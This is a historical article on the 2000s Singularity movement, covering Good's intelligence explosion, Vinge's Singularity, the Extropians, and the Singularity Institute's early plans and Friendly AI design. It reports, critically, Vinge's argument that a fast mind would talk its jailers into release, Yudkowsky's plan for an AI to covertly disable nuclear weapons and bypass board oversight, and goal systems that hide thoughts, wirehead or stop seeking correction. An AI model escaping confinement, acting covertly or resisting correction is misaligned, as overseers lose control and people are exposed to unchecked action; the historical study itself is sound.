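# The Singularity movement of the 2000s: the Singularity Institute, the transhumanist blogs, and what became of them

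## Before 2000: where the idea of a technological singularity came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually in the form of minds smarter than human ones, changes the world beyond ordinary prediction. In the 2000s a small movement of futurists, programmers and nanotechnology writers came to believe that the Singularity was only decades away. Their main organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 2000. Few of their starting ideas were new. The idea of a runaway rise in machine intelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it famous with his forecast. Many of the people who took up both men's ideas met through the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists centred in California.

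The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, is a point at which an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' models put one at the center of a black hole. The first known use of the word for human history is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, without the superhuman machine that I. J. Good later added to the idea.

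### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked beside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, and had helped to build and run some of the first electronic computers. Turing himself expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, noted in a timeline of such ideas. Good reached a more exact version. He sketched it in a lecture of 1959 and set it out in the paper that everyone later cited, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes only a few sentences and has four steps:

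1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Later writers usually say superintelligence where Good said ultraintelligence: a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

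The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. A machine that beats every human engineer can improve on whatever human engineers would have built, but it does not follow from the definition that the machine can improve on itself, or that each generation will gain as much as the last. If each new machine gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and improvement would level off. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly, and how quickly they shrink depends on how hard the design problem is. No definition can settle that, though Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

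Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's passage tend to omit the paper's opening line, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They also tend to omit his condition that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good saw the machine as a rescue, from the arms race among other things on Barrat's reading, but also saw that it might not obey. His remedy was strange, since it relied on the machine itself to explain how to control it.

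Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess about the design has held up better. IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and he concluded that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine. So in the paper he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, because machines would design them. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

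### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first printed piece on the Singularity. In that column he made the comparison that gave the idea its name. Physics loses its power to predict at the singularity inside a black hole. According to the archived article *Technological singularity*, people similarly lose the power to predict what follows the creation of superintelligence. The movement later used "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole's singularity past which an outside observer can see nothing, as shorthand for this claim.

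Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast machines would improve, whereas Vinge's event horizon is about how little people today can know of what comes afterwards, and would hold even if the improvement were slow. Vinge considered his version modest. According to an Elon University profile of him, the writer Kevin Kelly quoted him as calling his vision "very narrow". He said that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones, and that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

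The fullest statement is the paper that Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March of that year. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
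- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He suspected they would be easier than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He proposed, among other things, that teams of humans and computers compete in chess tournaments. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might reach the Singularity first. He had hoped amplification would also be safer, but came to doubt it, because it could produce "a rather sinister elite" and because a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by a few million years of deadly human competition.

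The abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper opens with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." A friend had reminded Vinge that AI enthusiasts always say thirty years, so in the text he gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Nobody had built a superhuman mind by March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, but the range in the text extends to 2030.

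Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, where participants tried to estimate how far the computers of the time fell short of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, and the first self-aware machines to need hardware well beyond the brain's. If hardware took the full forty years to match the brain, there would be no time left before 2030 for this further work.

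Other participants gave very different estimates. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, the first gap closes in fifteen to twenty years and the second in fifty to sixty-six, around the middle of the twenty-first century. Vinge thought that in the second case there might never be a singularity. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

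Vinge did not think that anyone could choose to stop. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also distrusted confining the machine with physical barriers or built-in rules, an approach the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to release. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the rivals. This second argument applies however clever the machine is, as long as several builders compete and safety rules make their machines significantly less capable.

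The prisoner is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs fast. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog whose mind was sped up would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of thought. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the scariest.

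Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future somewhat conflicts with the several pages of his essay that describe what lies behind it. Post-Singularity minds, he wrote, would probably communicate at bandwidths far above speech, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Yet he never gave up the stronger wording. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience that events past the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe, and by then he thought the main risk of failure was that nobody could learn to write the necessary software.

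### The Extropians and their mailing list

Some of Vinge's readers wanted to live through the change he described. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the biological limits of body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, and for decades afterwards people with similar views were scattered among separate interests such as space colonies, life extension, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them).

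Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor, did much to bring them together. He and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, printing fifty copies. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers when it merged into the website in 1997.

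Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians and liked them better than their politics, described the group in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). He wrote that Extropians wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and to move human personalities into faster, more durable bodies and "thinking hardware". Most were also radical libertarians who favoured abolishing all or nearly all of the state, and their doctrine expressly ruled out socialist Extropians. Goertzel thought this combination of technological ambition and libertarianism made the movement unusual.

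Goertzel also recorded where this thinking could lead. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec, whom the Extropians admired, about the social effects of intelligent robots. Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, a gifted programmer who had left the Soviet Union illegally, once proposed, "tongue only halfway in cheek", that people who could not pay for air should suffocate. Goertzel added that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that Chislenko was unfailingly generous in person, and he warned against drawing conclusions about the psychology of Extropians from one man. More wrote of a future superior being who would "exude benevolence". He later moved away from the libertarian strain and replaced "spontaneous order" in his list of principles with "open society".

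People met on the list, whatever the official creed. On a mailing list of the 1990s, a subscriber sent a message to one address, and a server copied it to everyone else's inbox. Anyone could reply, usually under a few quoted lines of the earlier message, and the replies formed a thread. There was no front page or owner's column, so messages from a student in Sweden and a professor in Virginia appeared side by side. Blogs later gave each writer a site of their own, with readers' comments underneath.

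The surviving archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The messages cover Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, politics and AI, and vary widely in quality. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders cannot read most of the first five years, although some messages from 1996 and 1997 have since reached the public copy. This makes it hard to establish who first had which idea. After technical trouble around 2003, the list moved to a new platform and continued with many of the same people.

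Eliezer Yudkowsky was already writing about the Singularity in his teens. Nick Bostrom was a Swedish philosopher, and Robin Hanson was an economist. Drexler had made the case for molecular manufacturing, which means building products atom by atom, and Nick Szabo worked on digital money and contracts. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians predicted the years when people would live indefinitely and self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids, among other developments.

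People in this milieu argued about Vinge's wall, among other things. Hanson kept a web page of messages headed *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, and one of them disputes the claim that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. "We may be as ants to the post singularity intelligences", its writer conceded, but much simpler creatures survive among human beings by modelling only the parts of human behaviour that concern them, and people might do the same with their successors. The writer thought that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might yield such modest conclusions. This argument accepts most of what Vinge cared about, since posthuman thought stays out of reach, but it holds that some things can still be foreseen. Anyone who hoped to prepare for the Singularity had to believe at least that some things about it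 were predictable.

### The World Transhumanist Association

By the late 1990s some transhumanists wanted an organisation that a social democrat or a university department could join without embarrassment. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of all political views, hoping to shed the cultishness that critics had noticed in earlier gatherings. The Association began with the Transhumanist Declaration, a brief statement of shared principles, and a longer list of questions and answers, which Bostrom wrote with help from others and more than fifty people commented on. It also published a scholarly online journal.

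Bostrom's transhumanism differed politically from that of the Extropians mainly over who should benefit. Extropians trusted free markets and unhindered research to spread the gains, and Goertzel complained that they gave remarkably little attention to how this would happen. Bostrom's transhumanism explicitly aimed to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. Pearce went further in his own writings and wanted to use neurotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals. The Association stayed informal until 2001, when the sociologist James Hughes began organising it. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

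It was never a Singularity organisation. Transhumanists disagreed about whether progress in AI would bring a sudden break, and people could support longer lives and better memories without having a view on this. Those who put the Singularity first joined a smaller email list for "Singularitarians", which Yudkowsky ran.

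## 1996 to 2002: the Singularity Institute is founded to build a self-improving AI

Vernor Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as soon as possible and believed he knew how. He was a self-taught programmer, and was seventeen when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Less than four years later, he and two others set up a non-profit to build a self-improving AI.

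### The doubling argument

Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked, "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the opening lines onto her blog. They restate the trend more exactly each time, saying that speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years of work. A subjective year is a year as the worker experiences it, so an AI that runs twice as fast gets through two of them in one calendar year.

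Suppose AIs exactly as good as human engineers take over the research and move onto each new generation of computers as soon as it is ready. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months.

| Doublings completed | Time since the AIs took over | Speed compared with the start |
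|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10 | about 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 times |
| 20 | about 2 minutes short of 4 years | about a million times |

The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4. At four years the formula gives an infinite speed, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real computer could reach infinite speed, so the practical claim is that speed would shoot upward until it hit a physical limit.

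The result requires thinking speed to be the only limit on research. If the first generation instead took eighteen months to design and six months to make in a chip factory, and each doubling of speed halved only the design time, successive doublings would take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and so on, never less than six. Computers would still improve much faster than they do now, but their speed would never become infinite.

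Every doubling must also take the same amount of thinking as the one before. If each takes 50% more thinking than the last, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... and adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and the AIs double their speed every two years forever, just as the humans did. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down. The example also starts with AIs that already match human engineers, and doesn't explain how to build one.

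Yudkowsky later considered how far chip research depends on faster chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he asked what would happen if Intel's chip engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thought that anyone who expected progress to fall back to the 1998 rate would be "way off base". Computers are only one of the engineers' tools, and faster ones don't speed up the engineers' brains. In the essay the researchers themselves speed up, which should help far more, but Intel's experience doesn't show how much more.

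Computer chess is a better-documented example of possible diminishing returns. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plots the ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. Computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially, yet the ratings rose in a straight line. However, a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64 percent for novices and masters alike, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether chess shows diminishing returns therefore depends on whether progress in research is more like the ratings or the odds, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it.

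### Why speed was a duty

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two documents. One, *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined the people he hoped to recruit. Mark Plus had coined the word "Singularitarian" and let Yudkowsky take it over. Yudkowsky redefined it to mean someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. He claimed no special authority over the definition, and under his Principle of Independence, each person decided alone whether to be a Singularitarian.

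*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the work to be done in about 400 kilobytes of text, roughly the length of a book. Yudkowsky called it the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. He told the Extropians' mailing list that the target date was 2010, assuming they started soon, though he would have preferred 2005.

He chose the dates because he expected molecular manufacturing to soon give armies weapons far worse than nuclear ones, and he thought the world, left to itself, would end in a war fought with them. To compare technologies, he estimated the year each would arrive if progress continued as before, a measure he called "Current Rate No Singularity". He put AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He had given nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier after reports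 of breakthroughs and large investments. By these estimates, AI would arrive about ten years too late to prevent the war, and uploading far too late to help. But he believed that money and programmers could bring AI forward by a decade, and that a smarter-than-human mind could then keep the peace.

Yudkowsky did not think banning nanotechnology would help, because one of his rules was that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage. He applied the same rule to AI, and suggested keeping copies of all the work abroad so that the project could move to Australia or even China if American lawmakers interfered. He also wanted to hurry because about 150,000 people die every day, and he expected the deaths to stop once a superintelligence was in charge. By that count, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths.

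Yudkowsky's argument is sound enough if one accepts his deadline, but he had little to support the deadline. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and that he knew of no account of the stages by which nanotechnology would develop. He estimated that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. By 2020, nobody had built the machines he feared. He also assumed that the AI would not be very dangerous, a view he gave up over the next few years.

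### What was to be built, and by whom

Yudkowsky worked out the sequence backwards. He began with the finished AI, asked what its builders would need just beforehand, and repeated the question until he arrived at something a programmer could start on. The main stages, in the order of building, were:

1. **Flare**, a new programming language. He hoped to release a simplified first version within six months to a year.
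2. **Aicore**, a free framework for programs that can reason about a subject. He expected it to do something impressive within two to three years and to have many users after four.
3. Later versions of both, in which the AI becomes part of the programming language and copies of it all over the world exchange what they have learned.
4. A **self-optimizing compiler**. A compiler translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, and this one would understand programs well enough to rewrite any of them, including itself.
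5. **Elisson**, the self-improving AI at the end of the sequence.

Anyone could use and change the code in the early stages, as with the Linux operating system. Yudkowsky thought that no single team could afford to write a mind, so he wanted to give companies a reason to help. He pitched Aicore modestly, as a tool that would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He expected an industry to grow up around it, with profits that would pay for improvements that happened to lead towards Elisson.

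A non-profit Singularity Institute would look after the code and employ one or two programmers at first. Yudkowsky guessed that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He expected the money to come mainly from wealthy people in Silicon Valley and estimated that a full effort would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

In the last step of the Plan, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer available and run Elisson on it. He thought the AI would pass from well below human ability to well above it almost without pause, because each gain in intelligence would help it make the next. He had set out this idea earlier in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". In the Plan, he argued that a small change in brain design must bring a large gain in ability, because modern humans are better programmers than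 Neanderthals. No Neanderthal ever had the chance to program, so the comparison is hardly evidence. Once past human level, the AI would use a small basement laboratory to develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would then spread over the Earth and disable its nuclear weapons before anyone knew.

Yudkowsky worried more about the Institute's directors than about this machine. He described a nightmare scenario in which the AI is almost ready to run and the board members, realizing for the first time that it is real, "lose their nerve" or start to interfere with the design. He wanted the engineers to decide such questions, not a board, a government or a vote. Because the code would be public, the staff could check the board by leaving and starting another institute with it. He offered no comparable check on the engineers, saying only that someone who intimately understood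 the AI was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky called the machine he had in mind a seed AI. It would begin less intelligent than a human but be able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. This is close to Good's chain of ever better machines, except that Good's starts with a machine that already surpasses every human. Programmers would have to write only the first version of a seed AI.

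He set out the design in "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998 and heavily revised in 2000. It consisted of separate modules, one for each subject the AI had to deal with, such as pictures or chess or source code. He called them "domdules", for domain modules, and each needed four abilities:

- **Represent:** hold a model of the things in its subject.
- **Notice:** pick out simple facts about them, such as similarities and causes.
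- **Understand:** connect those facts with goals, so that the AI can tell what a part is for.
- **Invent:** start from a goal and design something that achieves it.

The module for source code mattered most. Humans have a large region of the brain devoted to vision but nothing comparable for code, so Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter working out a picture dot by dot. An AI with a "codic cortex" would see the structure of a program directly. It might therefore program well while it was still poor at most other things, and it would need that skill most for improving its own code.

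Yudkowsky did not consider every program that could rewrite itself a seed AI. A self-optimizing compiler could make its own code run faster, but he expected that once it had removed all the waste, it would be a highly optimized version of the same design with little left to improve. A seed AI would also have to invent new designs, which required something he could describe only as a spark of creativity. He and his colleagues planned to give Elisson "better thinking" as an explicit goal, meaning a better grasp of how to predict and change the world, and to explain to it the reasons for every part of its design.

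The best precedent Yudkowsky knew was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. It had done things that no human had done in game-playing and in the design of computer chips. In 2000 outsiders could not examine Eurisko's source code, so Yudkowsky had to judge it from Lenat's papers. He believed it was the only serious attempt at a whole artificial mind, and he took comfort in having no long history of failure to explain. AI researchers who defined a serious attempt differently could have counted several decades of failure.

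By 2001 the aims were much more modest. Yudkowsky (2001) named two early goals for the project in *Milestones for GISAI*. The parts had to work in isolation, and then they had to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, in which the programmers arranged every step in advance. His last big technical paper of the period, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", appeared in draft in April 2002. In it he divided a mind into five layers, each built from the one below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, which links thoughts into longer reasoning. He argued that an AI would have advantages that evolution never gave humans, above all the ability to inspect and change its own lower layers. He had no working program to test this theory on.

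### The Institute, SL4 and Flare

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. He had met Brian Atkins on the Extropians' list. They incorporated the Institute in Atlanta, Georgia, and on its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Plan had listed almost everything the founders needed, but it had not named anyone to found the organisation. Yudkowsky had written that he was extremely reluctant to do so because his personality did not suit the role, and had asked readers with charisma and organisational talent to get in touch.

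The Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. In their announcement, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, posted on its website as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the founders listed both Friendly AI and seed AI among their subjects. That June, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of how to give a self-improving AI benevolent goals.

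Much of the discussion took place on another mailing list, SL4, which had opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had proposed a scale of the technology that a person can contemplate calmly, which is not the same as the most advanced technology the person has heard of. It runs roughly as follows:

- **Level 0:** the technology of ordinary present-day life.
- **Level 1:** near-future developments such as virtual reality, or living to a hundred.
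- **Level 2:** the staples of science fiction, such as an end to ageing and travel between planets.
- **Level 3:** nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading.
- **Level 4:** the Singularity, and minds as far above humans as humans are above insects.

So the list was for people whom the Singularity no longer alarmed. Yudkowsky also used the scale to guide publicity, advising writers not to take an audience up more than two levels at once if they could avoid it. An article for readers at level 1 or 2 could discuss AI and nanotechnology but should leave out godlike superintelligences. He insisted that the article should not seem like a lie to anyone who later read the full story. He estimated that it would take at least a thousand readers to find each useful recruit.

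Because the scale sorts people by comfort, its users can easily treat an objection as a symptom of shock and overlook the argument in it. Yudkowsky did ask writers to present the risks as well as the benefits, but the Plan has far more on how to avoid frightening people than on what an informed critic might say.

The Institute's one large programming project was Flare, a language it launched in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Yudkowsky called the language "annotative". Most languages let programmers write comments beside the code, but the computer ignores them. Flare would store both programs and data in XML, a standard format for labelled text, so that anyone could attach a note to any part of a program and other programs could read and use it. An AI improving its own code would then find a record of what each part was for.

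When he published the Plan, Yudkowsky had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software that has been announced but not written). He had put Flare first because it was the easiest stage and he could hand it to somebody else while he worked on the AI. Two weeks after the launch, he reminded the SL4 list that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", although he still thought the AI would need it. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

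### Why the plans were dropped

The Plan lasted eight months in its original form before Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000. While revising "Coding a Transhuman AI", he had come to think that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had supposed, in which case there was no need to create an AI industry first. A private team could build the AI in three stages, and the code would no longer be open to all. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

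Yudkowsky had planned for engineers to be free to take the public code elsewhere if the board grew nervous, and secrecy weakened that safeguard. It also meant that the Institute needed a few exceptional people instead of many volunteers, and it had trouble finding them. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute still lacked an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality. Meanwhile he had realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality, which made building one quickly look much less attractive.

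On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the essay, the Plan, the Principles and both accounts of seed AI. He judges "Levels of Organization" no longer useful for building an AI from scratch, though still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He also says the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady improvement of computer chips that was the starting point of his doubling argument. He kept the idea of a self-improving machine, and looked for a mathematical theory of how a mind could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting, without losing its original goals.

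## 2000 to 2008: how the Institute came to treat superintelligence as a danger

The Singularity Institute's founders wanted to speed up AI, but they also wrote safety into its purpose from the start. Short histories usually say they turned to safety in 2005. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky completely changed his view of what would happen if nobody took precautions. Timelines Wiki has collected the statements of purpose from the Institute's yearly tax forms.

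| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the theory of "safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", foster research, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
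| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", and to build one "as necessary" |

The wording did not change in 2005. The larger shift came in 2010 and 2013, when the Institute's aim changed from building the machine to making sure it turned out well, whoever built it.

A charity fills in the form for 2000 after the year has ended, so the first entry doesn't prove what the founders thought in July 2000. The evidence from 2001 is firmer. Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* that April. In May, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, published an introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. The Institute published its own guidelines on 14 June and the finished, book-length version of *Creating Friendly AI* a day later.

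The 2005 date may come from the Institute's public activity. The Institute moved to California that February and gave talks on AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophes.

### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, not to suggest that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved.

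He also planned for the worst case. He wrote that a cautious forecaster assumes half as many cars as expected will use a new toll bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them heavy trucks. So he assumed that the AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers had made basic philosophical mistakes.

If the programmers will make mistakes, they cannot rely on a list of rules. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished between the decisions an AI should make, its ability to learn them, and its desire to learn them. He thought that AI researchers would have to solve the learning problem anyway, and that the desire to learn was the part specific to Friendly AI.

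The design starts by distinguishing supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because they lead to something else. Opening the car door in order to drive to work is a subgoal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action is worth 14.81 points, and some event has an 83 percent chance of leading to it. The event is then worth 83 percent of 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's worth falls to 10.06, the event's falls automatically to 8.35.

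New facts can correct a subgoal in this way. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire, and will stop once it learns better. But no fact about fire or water will make it stop wanting a wet sponge. An error in the supergoal is therefore much harder to fix, and the fix depends on how the AI thinks of that goal. Yudkowsky compared three possibilities:

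- **Friendliness is whatever the AI has stored under that name.** The AI could then succeed by replacing the stored description with something easier. Yudkowsky called this wireheading, a term for stimulating the brain's reward centre directly.
- **Friendliness is one fixed description.** The AI would not cheat, but it would defend the description against its own programmers, mistakes included.
- **Friendliness is something outside the AI, which the description only approximates.** The AI would treat the description as a hypothesis and accept evidence that corrects it.

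He chose the outside standard and named the approach "external reference semantics". The programmers' remarks then count as evidence. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is 90 percent sure that some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to be usually right and sometimes silent, so it imagines 100,000 cases:

| What the programmers say | Action is Friendly | Action is unFriendly | Chance that it is Friendly |
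|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single remark from a programmer almost settles the matter, even against a strong initial opinion held by the AI. If the programmers say nothing, that counts slightly in the action's favour, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad.

The same arithmetic gives the AI a reason to want correction. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being truly Friendly. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI unsure between two accounts of Friendliness chooses correctly 90 percent of the time if it asks the programmers and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. Asking therefore serves the AI's own goal, and doing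 anything that would stop the programmers from answering works against it.

The incentive to ask weakens as the AI grows more certain. Once it is 99.86 percent sure, another question can improve its chances by at most 0.14 percentage points, and a small drawback to asking would outweigh that. An AI that had become confident in a wrong answer would stop asking when it most needed to. The AI also trusts the programmers at first because they typed in a statement that they know what Friendliness is. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and considered the problem "not fatal" but "both irreducible and real".

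Yudkowsky proposed, as a working assumption, that the AI should prevent involuntary pain and death and help people get what they ask for. In the extreme version, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would run all the matter in human space as an operating system runs a computer, and harming someone without their consent would be physically impossible.

### The naturalistic awakening

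In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought of Friendly AI as a precaution. He recommended it "just to be sure", but did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He described his later change of mind in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a blog post of September 2008.

Yudkowsky had made the original mistake earlier, at sixteen. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called it "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality. He had concluded that to create a Friendly AI he only needed to build a powerful self-improving mind and send it on its way. On that view, a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right, much as it would work out physics, and then do it. At twenty, between September 1999 and September 2000, he acknowledged that there was a problem.

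The last step came from a science fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot involved a physical effect that brings about a chosen outcome without any thinking, by forcing the events that lead to it to happen too. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without foresight. The effect gave him a third case, and he decided that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

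The idea changed his view of AI because it left out the word "mind", which makes people imagine something with human wants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can steer the world if it predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those results by some rule, and takes the action with the best score. The scoring rule is called a utility function.
2. The rule can score anything, such as human happiness or the number of paperclips, and the predicting part works equally well in every case.
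3. Learning more improves the predictions and leaves the rule alone. A machine could learn everything about human morality and use it only to predict what humans will do.
4. Humans need particular conditions to stay alive. If the rule ignores those conditions, the machine has no reason to preserve them.

Yudkowsky then reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997. As far as he could make sense of it, the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run", and killed everyone in the process. He asked how he had missed this "for six damned years". He warned that he no longer remembered the order of events, or even the year. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the final step to 2003, which fits the six years.

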